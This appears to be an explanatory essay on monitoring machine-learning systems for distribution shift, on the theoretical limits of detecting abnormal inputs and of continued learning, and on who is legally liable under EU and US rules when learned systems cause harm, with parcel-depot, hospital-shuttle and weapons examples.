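The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares new data with a reference sample. According to *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024), engineers typically run such tests on a model's inputs and predictions when they don't have the right answers to check the predictions against. "Normal" then means "like the reference sample", which a program can check each evening. But if the sample was collected in a spring when a courier's faulty printer kept spoiling labels, spoiled labels count as normal.

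*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring that uses information from outside the model. It distinguishes several checks on a system's inputs. Drift detection compares whole batches, as the brightness test does. Data validation checks for broken data, such as a file with no picture in it. Out-of-distribution detection examines one input at a time and flags any that lies far from the training examples.

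Any of these checks can raise an alarm about a harmless change. With a million photographs in each sample, the brightness test would flag a gap of 0.2 points, which is unlikely to affect the sorter. Leest and colleagues list "alert fatigue" among the main complaints of people who run such monitors. Whether a change does harm also depends on the model. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) gives an example of one shift that has opposite effects on two classifiers. A test that uses only the inputs would produce the same result for both.

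Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, therefore monitor disagreement. Their network produces a range of plausible answers to each input, from which they draw many alternative sets of predictions. For a batch of normal inputs, they record the highest rate at which any of these sets disagrees with the model's main answers. They repeat this on many normal batches to learn how much disagreement is usual. Once the model is deployed, they calculate the same figure for each new batch and raise an alarm if it reaches, say, the top 5% of the normal figures.

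As in Ben-David's inequality, disagreement between models is a sign of error. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their monitor detects harmful shifts without flagging harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the kind of shift. If the alternative models all make the same errors, their disagreement may not rise.

### A model of normal engines

A monitor can also learn in detail what normal operation looks like. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection* for simulated aircraft engines that run from good health to failure. Breakdowns are rare and varied, so they trained their model only on healthy engines, using short windows of sensor readings.

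The model gives each window an anomaly score, which is the sum of three measures: how badly the model predicts the next readings, how badly it reconstructs each sensor's readings from those of the other sensors, and how far its internal summary of the window lies from the healthy average. Nie and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 95% of a separate set of healthy windows scored below it.

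Across four data sets, the monitor passed between 93% and 97% of windows from healthy engines that the model had not been trained on. In the hardest data set, which had six operating conditions and two kinds of fault, it flagged 91% of windows from engines close to failure.

Their most interesting test used only healthy readings. They replaced some sensors' readings in one window with those from another. When the two windows came from different operating conditions, every altered window crossed the threshold in the two data sets that had several conditions. When they came from the same condition, only 5 to 9% did. Each reading was normal individually, so a monitor that checked one sensor at a time would have missed the mismatch. A monitor like the one tested might notice the combination of clear tape and dim light at the depot, even if it accepted either alone.

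There are reasons to be cautious about the method. A much simpler one, which compares each window with the most similar healthy ones, was better at ranking abnormal windows above healthy ones in the hardest data set, with an AUROC of 0.996 against 0.984. Nie and colleagues also report 0.998 for their own model after using abnormal examples to adjust it. They say this adjustment moves only the threshold, but moving the threshold can't change AUROC. The adjusted figures exactly match those they give elsewhere for different combinations of the score's three parts, so the abnormal examples probably also influenced the choice of combination.

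A few abnormal examples could also do more harm than good. Using one to help set the threshold cut the share of abnormal windows detected in the hardest data set from 91% to 44%, and using two cut it to 42%. Nie and colleagues explain that such a small sample may represent only one engine or one stage of wear. They describe the work as an early check on one simulated benchmark.

### Why most alarms are false

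Suppose that one parcel in 1,000 is abnormal. A detector catches 95% of the abnormal parcels and also raises a false alarm on 5% of the normal ones. Out of 100,000 parcels, 100 are abnormal, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are real is

*95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%*

On average, one in 54 flagged parcels is abnormal. The detector correctly classifies 95% of normal parcels and 95% of abnormal ones, but normal parcels are so much more common that most alarms are false. To make half the alarms real without missing more abnormal parcels, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

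Tests of detectors often hide this problem because they include so many abnormal cases. The rates that Nie and colleagues report for their hardest data set imply that about a quarter of the windows were abnormal, and 91% of the alarms were real. If only one window in 1,000 had been abnormal, about 3% of the alarms from the same monitor with the same threshold would have been real.

Counting alarms over a day, like counting errors, reveals only disturbances that affect many parcels. With 10,000 parcels, the depot expects about 500 false alarms on a normal day. If 5% of parcels arrive with glossy labels and the detector catches 95% of those, the count rises to about 950. But if one parcel in 1,000 is abnormal, the count rises only to about 509, so catching rare, dangerous parcels requires a detector with very few false alarms.

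Repeating a test also raises the chance of a false alarm. A brightness test run daily with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of going off at least once in 30 normal days, if the days are independent. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses this by requiring its method to control false alarms. Its null hypothesis is that no harmful shift has occurred, so a harmless change should not set off the alarm either.

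### What the inputs can't reveal

Even a monitor with unlimited data can miss a complete failure. Two depots might receive the same mix of parcels, but one keeps the original lorry routes and the other now sends its York parcels on the Leeds lorry. Any set of photographs is equally likely at both, so a monitor that gets only photographs is equally likely to raise an alarm at either. If the engineers have limited false alarms to 5% of weeks at the first depot, the monitor will also raise an alarm in only 5% of weeks at the second, which is no better than raising alarms at random. A larger network or a longer record would not help, because this is true of any calculation on the photographs.

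*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this on two kinds of data. When only the relation between inputs and answers changed, none of the monitor's indicators changed at all. They could not have changed, because the monitor had no access to that relation.

The argument covers only the inputs the monitor receives. The York change doesn't show in the photographs, but it does show in the depot's route plan, so a monitor that also reads the plan can raise an alarm on the first day. Leest and colleagues point out that a change in the relation between inputs and answers usually involves a variable that the model doesn't observe. They argue for using context partly because such a variable may be recorded elsewhere. Somebody still has to think of the route plan beforehand, so this method has the same weakness as a list of conditions.

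Checking a small sample of answers doesn't require that foresight, and it can reveal a change that a million photographs alone can't. Suppose staff pick 200 sorted parcels at random each day and look up the right lorry for each. At the usual error rate of 4%, they would expect eight errors and find 14 or more on only about 3% of days. After the York change, they would expect nearly 20 errors and find 14 or more on more than nine days in ten.

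However, the right answer may arrive late or never. Nguyen and colleagues tested their monitor on a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. Checking that model's predictions against the outcomes can take up to two weeks, and a doctor who acts on a prediction may change the outcome.

### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

When abnormal conditions change the inputs, a detector can look for that change. But it has to learn from normal cases alone and then recognise kinds of abnormality it has never seen. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, shows when this is possible.

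In one formal model of detection, normal inputs come from one distribution, abnormal inputs come from another, and the system receives a mixture of the two in use. The learner is trained only on normal examples. Detection is "learnable" for a collection of such pairs of distributions if a single algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every pair, given enough normal examples.

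No algorithm that learns only from normal examples can find the best detector for every possible pair of normal and abnormal conditions. Suppose that 1% of normal parcels have smudged labels. In one depot, nearly all the abnormal parcels are smudged too, and there are so many of them that the best detector flags every smudged parcel. In another, the abnormal parcels look quite different, and the best detector accepts smudged parcels. Normal parcels are the same in both depots, so the learner gets the same examples and can't find the best detector for both.

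The difficulty remains even when no picture is ever normal in one case and abnormal in another. Fang and colleagues proved that, for detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, this separation is enough only if there are finitely many possible inputs. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but too large for this to help much in practice. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

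Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues by showing that separation isn't always enough, even with no preset limit on how many examples the learner may use. But they also showed that detection becomes possible if every abnormal input is more than some known distance *τ* from every normal one.

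A detector can then accept any input within *τ* of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts an abnormal input, because nothing abnormal lies that close to a normal one. Its false alarms become rarer as normal examples accumulate, though this may take a very long time. Suppose each input has ten measurements between 0 and 1, and *τ* is 0.1 in any one measurement. Dividing the space into boxes with sides of 0.1 gives ten billion boxes. If normal inputs were spread evenly over all of them, the learner would need billions of examples. Real inputs usually occupy a far smaller region, which may partly explain why detectors work better in practice than the pessimistic theorems suggest.

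The distance *τ* is an assumption about abnormal cases, and no number of normal cases can confirm it. The assumption is reasonable for a cat that has wandered onto the belt, but it fails when a printer changes one digit of a label's postcode to another, because the picture then looks exactly like one of a normal parcel for somewhere else.

### What to do after an alarm

Garov and Chaudhuri say the simplest response to an unfamiliar input is to detect it and decline to classify it. The depot can do this by sending flagged parcels to a worker. The detector above would flag 509 parcels a day, which is just under three hours' work at 20 seconds each. If each alarm instead stopped the belt for five minutes, the stoppages would add up to more than 42 hours a day. The number of false alarms a system can tolerate therefore depends on how much work or delay its fallback causes.

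The fallback also has to work in the abnormal conditions that trigger it. When traffic lights went dark all over San Francisco, Waymo's cars asked for confirmation as a precaution, but they made too many requests for the process to handle. A hospital shuttle can stop safely on a closed service road, but a car that stops in the middle of a crossing is a hazard. Engineers have to test the fallback under the same disturbances as the system, including many alarms at once.

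An alarm doesn't identify the right remedy. Leest and colleagues give the example of a shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. The recorded page visits of younger users suddenly drop, and the monitor raises an alarm. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineers should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records, in which case somebody has to repair the software that delivers them. The drop looks the same in all three cases, so an engineer has to check error logs, campaign dates and market news to tell which one occurred. Automatic retraining would be a mistake if the records were corrupt, because the model would learn from the corrupt data.

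### Does continued learning remove the need for stability?

*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) provides a precise way to test whether a machine that never stops learning can adapt to whatever happens, and so needs no stable environment.

Suppose the depot chooses its camera's exposure at each of *T* steps. At step *t*, an exposure *x* causes a loss *f_t(x)*, such as the number of misrouted parcels. The loss curve is convex, roughly a single valley, which moves as the light changes. The depot then gets a noisy estimate of the curve's slope at the exposure it chose. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of somebody who knew the best exposure for every step in advance.

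Besbes and colleagues measure how much the environment changes by adding up, over all steps, the largest change in cost at any exposure:

*V = Σ max_x |f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x)|*

If the curve never changes, the best methods can keep regret to about √*T*. If it changes by up to *V* in total, then whatever method the depot uses, some sequence of curves gives a regret of at least

*C × V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)*

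where *C* is a constant. A suitable method achieves this rate, so the bound can't be much improved. Ignoring constants, a million steps give these figures:

| Total change *V* | Regret | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

In a changing environment, the regret per step is the cube root of the average change per step, *V*/*T*. To halve its regret per step, the depot needs an environment that changes at one eighth of the rate. When total change grows in proportion to time, as in the last row, the regret per step never falls towards zero. Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this.

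Their proof of the lower bound shows why. It divides time into blocks, and a coin toss at the start of each block picks one of two cost curves that are almost flat and hard to tell apart. The learner needs several noisy observations to work out which curve it has. If the blocks are short enough, the next toss comes before the learner has worked this out.

Slow change is manageable because the learner can discard old data. Besbes and colleagues analyse a procedure that restarts an ordinary learning method every *Δ* steps. Longer blocks give the method more data, but more of the data are out of date. For a million steps, the best block length is roughly 4,000 steps if *V* is 1 and 40 steps if *V* is 1,000, again ignoring constants. When change is fast, the machine therefore has very little usable data.

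The measure of change is rather strict, since it counts a large change in cost even at an exposure that nobody would choose. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under Lp,q-Variation Measures* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2017) generalised the bounds to measures that give less weight to changes that are brief or affect only a small part of the range.

The negative result also concerns the worst possible sequence, but change in real environments often follows a pattern. If the depot's lamps alternate between two settings every hour, total change grows in proportion to time, but a machine that has the timetable can keep up easily as long as the timetable stays fixed. Besbes and colleagues note that engineers who use Kalman filters, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity, typically face change that grows at this rate and rely on its known structure.

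So continued learning weakens the condition. The environment no longer has to stay as it was in training, but it has to change slowly enough for the machine to keep up, or in a pattern the machine can use. The machine also needs feedback after its choices. Without it, a sorter could keep learning from photographs and still send the York parcels to the wrong place. Continued learning also creates a problem for the buyer, because a machine that has changed since its test is no longer the *M* that the maker's guarantee describes.

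### A guarantee for any sequence of data

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) proved a guarantee for a method that predicts a set of possible answers. The guarantee holds no matter how fast the environment changes.

Suppose the manager wants a daily range for the number of parcels that is right on 90% of days. Ordinary conformal prediction sets the range using the errors of past forecasts. If 90% of those forecasts were within 800 parcels of the true number, tomorrow's range is the forecast plus or minus 800. This works if the days are exchangeable, because tomorrow's error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of errors. If the forecasts get worse in December, the range will be right on fewer than 90% of days.

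Gibbs and Candès replace the fixed miss rate *α*, here 10%, with a number *α_t* that changes after every forecast:

*α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)*

Here *err_t* is 1 if the range missed the true number and 0 if it contained it, and *γ* is a step size, which they set at 0.005. The range for day *t* is wide enough to have covered a share 1 − *α_t* of the past errors. Each miss lowers *α_t* by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next range slightly. Nine successes offset one miss, which is the desired ratio.

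After *T* forecasts, the actual share of misses satisfies

*|average of err_t − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)*

whatever the data, even if an opponent chose them. The proof is short. Once *α_t* falls below 0, the range becomes infinite and can't miss, so *α_t* must rise again. Once it goes above 1, the range is empty and must miss, so *α_t* must fall. It therefore stays between −*γ* and 1 + *γ*. But *α_t* moves away from its starting value only if misses are too common or too rare, so their total can't stray far from the target either.

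Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. They show four stocks for which the fixed version clearly failed. For example, it didn't cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year periods, the adaptive version's coverage stayed within chance variation of 90%.

This guarantee does not cover everything a user wants, so it does not refute the claim that learned systems need a stable environment. Its bound is loose until the system has made many forecasts. With *α₁* at 0.1 and *γ* at 0.005, the bound after 1,000 forecasts is 18 points, so up to 28% of the ranges could have missed. Reducing it to one point takes 18,100 forecasts, or about 50 years at one a day. A larger *γ* shortens the wait but makes the ranges fluctuate more.

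The method also needs the true answer after every forecast. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) offers a much weaker guarantee that requires less feedback. With 100 candidate thresholds and a million predictions, expected coverage could fall short of the target by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 0.02 points under the Gibbs and Candès bound.

The guarantee's main weakness is that it concerns only an average, so the ranges can be useless. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) shows this with a "Trivial Predictor" that ignores the data. To reach 90% coverage, it gives an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) also point out that long-run coverage doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any particular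 time. They get closer to reliable coverage at each moment by assuming that the data are independent and measuring how much their distribution changes, through either occasional jumps or smooth drift, but this stronger guarantee again requires a limit on change.

Adaptive conformal inference can behave like the Trivial Predictor. If conditions become so erratic that every finite range misses, *α_t* falls below zero and the method gives infinite ranges until *α_t* rises above zero again. The next finite range then misses too. In the long run, about nine ranges in ten are infinite and the tenth is wrong, so coverage is still 90%. A sorter using the method to choose a set of possible lorries would list every lorry for nine parcels in ten, and staff would have to sort those by hand.

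## Who answers for harm when conditions are not normal?

Monitoring and continued learning make harm less likely but can't rule it out. Suppose a helicopter lands and blows dust over the sensors of the hospital shuttle with nine written limits, and the shuttle then hits a visitor. The maker had tested the shuttle carefully, the hospital had kept within every limit, and the pilot had landed on the usual pad, but nobody had thought of dust. The visitor has a broken leg and wants to know who will pay for the injury.

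### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that traditional ideas of responsibility break down for learning machines. Marino and Tamburrini set out his argument in four steps:

1. Programmers, manufacturers and users may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do in normal operating environments, so they can't choose their own actions on the basis of such a prediction.
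2. None of them therefore has full control over the chain of events that leads from building the robot to the damage.
3. People are responsible only for what they control, so none of them is responsible.
4. Nobody else can be responsible either, which leaves a gap.

The argument applies even without the dust, because its first step concerns *normal* environments. If Matthias is right, the visitor might have nobody to hold responsible on a clear day either. The visitor can't hold the shuttle itself liable. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that neither national nor international law recognises an AI system as a legal subject that could owe anybody money.

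Marino and Tamburrini reply that Matthias applies the control requirement too broadly. Courts have long made people pay for damage they didn't control, though moral blame may require control. Parents can be liable for what their children do, pet owners for their animals, and factory owners for their workers. Producers can be liable on even weaker causal connections, under the old maxim that whoever takes the benefits of an activity also bears its costs. For learning robots, society has to work out what damage might occur, how much of it is tolerable and how to share out the compensation. Marino and Tamburrini want computer scientists and the other people affected to help write these rules.

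This reply works for compensation, because someone can be required to pay the visitor's hospital bill without deserving blame. But parents are a weaker comparison than producers. As Marino and Tamburrini describe it, parents are liable in certain circumstances when they have failed to educate, care for or supervise the child properly, so their liability still depends on a kind of control, over the upbringing if not over the broken window. The reply also doesn't settle which of the many people behind a learned system should pay, and it doesn't narrow the gap in moral responsibility.

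That moral gap is probably smaller than Matthias thought. The depot's manager can't predict which parcels the sorter will misroute, but she knows that it misroutes about 400 a day, and she can keep medicines off the belt. She controls the risk, if not each error, and people can deserve blame for the risks they take with others' safety. The gap remains for harm of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected, and it isn't obvious that anyone deserves blame for that, any more than for a lightning strike.

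### What the injured person has to prove

Fernández Llorca and colleagues distinguish three legal routes to compensation. For the visitor they look like this:

| Kind of liability | What she has to prove | Her difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | somebody caused the injury on purpose or through negligence | everyone may have taken reasonable care |
| Strict | a risk that the law assigns to somebody came about and hurt her | the law has to assign the risk of shuttles to somebody |
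| Product | the shuttle was defective, and the defect caused the injury | she has to show what went wrong inside it |

Machine learning makes it particularly hard to prove what caused a harm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues give four reasons: the systems learn statistical patterns rather than causes, their workings are opaque, they behave unpredictably in new situations, and they may have changed since they were sold. An expert would face these difficulties even with the maker's documents, training data and logs.

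### The proviso as a disclaimer

A guarantee that holds "under normal conditions" can make it harder for the user to hold anyone responsible for harm. The user may have to show that conditions were normal, and the evidence often disappears, as when dust in the air settles within minutes.

In a hypothetical set of 100 similar accidents, the evidence shows that conditions were normal in 40 and abnormal in 20, and no evidence survives for the other 40. The maker pays for 40 accidents if users have to prove that conditions were normal, but for 80 if it has to prove that they were abnormal. A vague proviso about normal conditions increases the maker's advantage, because somebody can usually find something unusual about the day of an accident.

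Moving a risk to the user is sometimes fair. The hospital can read a rain gauge and has staff on the spot to stop the shuttle, so it makes sense for the hospital to answer for running it in a downpour. This reasoning fails when the user has never heard of the condition or can't check it. A depot can hardly answer for its sorter's reliance on barcodes if even the maker didn't know about it.

Whether the maker should have known depends mostly on how common the condition is where the product will be used, whether it has disrupted similar systems, and how much a test would have cost. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a mainly American doctrine under which a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk. Suppose a sensor-cleaning device costs €300 per shuttle. Without it, each shuttle has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident caused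 by dust during its life, at an average cost of €2 million. The expected loss is €1,000 per shuttle, so leaving out the device looks unreasonable.

The maker needed to foresee only that something might cover the sensors, not that a helicopter would be involved. A shuttle that stops when its sensors are covered would cope with dust, wet leaves and a plastic bag, even if its designers had imagined none of them. Designers can often foresee a kind of problem without foreseeing the particular event that causes it. That makes "nobody could have thought of this" a weaker excuse than the endless list of possible perturbing factors suggests.

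### What makers must state before they sell

The European Union's AI Act gives makers duties to meet before anyone is hurt. The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, so a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays is a better example here than the shuttle.

*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires the maker to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the classifier for its intended purpose. The maker must also estimate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a tired doctor might run an adult's X-ray through software meant for children. *Recital 65*, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, adds the risks that arise from the interaction between a system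 and its environment.

The maker's duties under Article 9 of the EU AI Act cover only risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or by giving information. The maker must test the system against probabilistic thresholds it has set beforehand, and the remaining risk must be acceptable rather than zero. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, traces this mixture of duties and limits to the principles of precaution and proportionality.

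The European Commission's text of *Article 13* comes closest to a legal version of the normality proviso. The instructions must state the level of accuracy that the maker found in tests and that users can expect. They must also list any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy, which are in effect perturbing factors, and, where appropriate, specify the input data. A maker can't list every such factor, but it can list the ones it knows about and the ones it ought to foresee.

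Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and resilience to errors that arise in its environment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects robustness with distribution shift and gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine. Published classifiers have often done worse on another hospital's images, so a maker would find it hard to argue that a change of X-ray machine was unforeseeable.

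Although the Act entered into force in August 2024, these duties don't apply yet. All the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on sale by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The same regulation moved machinery, which includes many robots, to a part of the Act's product list where sector law sets most of the duties. Articles 9, 13 and 15 may therefore matter less than they appear to for a buyer of the learning robots that Marino and Tamburrini had in mind.

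### Who pays afterwards

The visitor's own claim would come under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) if the maker put the shuttle on the market after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) The maker is liable for a defective product even if it was not at fault, and software counts as a product.

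Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts consider both the instructions and how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. According to the recitals, warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as misuse by children or by someone who loses concentration at a machine. Under the Directive, a contract can't limit what the maker owes an injured person. So a line in the manual that excludes "abnormal conditions" wouldn't by itself defeat the visitor's claim, although it could affect how much safety a court thinks the public may expect.

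Normal conditions also affect the burden of proof. The visitor usually has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court will presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use "or under ordinary circumstances". The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A shuttle that drives into somebody on a clear day seems to meet this test. If the shuttle hit her in the dust, she would have to argue that driving near a helipad is a foreseeable use of a hospital shuttle, which it surely is.

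Two other presumptions could help her. One applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, so the AI Act's duties may influence who pays. The other applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and needn't explain how the AI works. Fernández Llorca and colleagues had called for such relief two years earlier. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

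The maker also has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The maker's own knowledge makes no difference. An engineer with a leaf blower and a bag of dust could have found the shuttle's weakness in an afternoon, so the defence would probably fail. It is more likely to succeed for a fault that only one in a million combinations of conditions would trigger, and courts will have to decide how much searching they expect of makers. Blaming the pilot wouldn't help, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. The victim's own carelessness might reduce it, for example if she stepped onto the road while looking at her phone.

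The Directive offers businesses much less, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes both purely financial losses and damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A depot whose sorter performs badly in December has to rely on its contract with the maker, where the words "under normal conditions" may be fully enforceable. Its lawyers should ask for a limit that both sides can measure, such as "glare on no more than 2% of the label".

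### Products that go on learning

When a machine keeps learning, it is harder to say whose product did the damage. The Directive requires courts to consider how continued learning affects a product's safety. According to the recitals, a maker whose design allows a product to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that results. This treats unpredictability as a risk the maker chose to create, and is almost a direct reply to Matthias, who saw it as a reason why nobody is responsible.

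Makers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Their control lasts as long as they can supply updates. If the hospital opens its helipad two years after buying the shuttle, a maker that sends out software every month may not be able to defend itself by showing that the shuttle was safe when it left the factory. The rule therefore gives makers a reason to track changes in the environment as well as faults in the machine.

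Under the recitals, a product that changes substantially through learning counts as a new product from the moment of the change. Where safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or raises the risk. Anyone who makes such a change outside the manufacturer's control and then puts the product into service is liable as a manufacturer. A hospital that retrains its shuttle on its own roads could therefore legally become the shuttle's manufacturer.

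The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical software in advance. Under a December 2022 law, a maker may submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce each one, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

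The Epic Sepsis Model, which needs different alarm thresholds at different institutions, shows how this could work. A hypothetical plan might let the maker set the threshold between 10 and 40 at each new hospital, if the alarm catches at least 60% of the sepsis cases in 2,000 local records that the maker hasn't used to choose the threshold. A threshold of 45, or an extension to children, would need new approval. A related rule in Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions to state any changes that the maker decided on in advance.

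Such plans partly solve the problem of machines that change by learning after they are tested, because each new version has to pass its own test before patients depend on it. But a plan can include only changes its writers foresaw, and it doesn't easily suit a machine that adjusts itself from minute to minute. For European makers, the European Commission's text of *Recital 155* describes monitoring after sale as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn.

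### Weapons and an enemy who looks for weak points

Liability for the shuttle depended on whether its maker should have foreseen dust. In war, an enemy deliberately tries to create conditions that make a system fail. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems built exclusively for military use, so the main legal limits come from the laws of war. These require armies to distinguish military targets from civilians, and they prohibit weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.

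Wiener warned that learning machines would be dangerous in war. According to Asaro, in 2013 Roberto Cordeschi extended Wiener's argument about unreliable machines to the interaction between people and machines, which he also considered inherently unreliable. Cordeschi then examined the precautionary principle, which in its strong form forbids a technology that might do grave harm until somebody has shown it to be safe. He found the principle inadequate and concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons, which Asaro and others had called for, was unworkable. Asaro disagrees and defends the practical value of a ban.

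The strong principle can't help anyone choose between the options, because it rules out all of them. No learned weapon could pass, because proof of its safety would need a complete list of the conditions that might disrupt it. A frightened nineteen-year-old with a rifle couldn't pass either, and giving up a defensive system can also lead to deaths. This is an objection to demanding proof, though, and a ban could rest on weaker grounds, such as evidence that these weapons are more likely than soldiers to kill civilians.

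Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that we should ask how reliable a weapon is for a given task in the hands of a given user, because no weapon has a single degree of reliability. A rifle that seldom jams in a temperate forest may jam more often in a swamp and even more often in a sandy desert. A trained marine, who will clear the sand out, may still get better results in the desert than a novice gets in a laboratory. For an autonomous weapon, the "user" includes the crew that maintains it and counters enemy jamming.

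Wood's best example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and generally can't distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If somebody fires it where both are present and it destroys the civilian one, the missile has worked as designed. Wood blames the people who negligently used it in an unsuitable environment. There is no responsibility gap in this case because the missile follows a simple rule that the commander could have known.

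That reasoning is sound for the missile but weaker for a weapon that has learned to recognise targets. People may not know which features of a scene the weapon relies on, so a commander can't easily choose an environment to suit it. Wood replies to a similar worry that combat dogs are opaque too and can still be highly reliable. But handlers know from long experience what upsets dogs, and an enemy can't study one captured dog to find a pattern that fools all the others.

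An enemy can also change how often a weapon meets the cases it gets wrong. Suppose that a target recogniser makes mistakes in 80% of scenes with a certain kind of camouflage netting and in 0.2% of all others. If the netting appears in 1% of test scenes, the overall error rate is

*0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 0.2% = 1.0%*

Once the enemy discovers the weakness and puts the netting in half of all scenes, the error rate rises to about 40%. If the errors include mistaking ambulances for trucks, civilians are harmed. A maker or commander can't plausibly call such a change unforeseeable, because everyone knows an enemy will look for weaknesses, even if nobody can predict which one they will find.

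A commander can still limit the harm by relying on a condition that doesn't depend on how the weapon works. Wood describes an autonomous system that clears an enemy trench within a short period and a strictly military area. The commander needs to know that no civilians are there, as he would before ordering artillery to shell the same trench, but he doesn't need to know what the system looks for. Either weapon would endanger soldiers who try to surrender. If the commander relied on last week's reconnaissance and families have since taken shelter in the trench, he answers for not having checked again.
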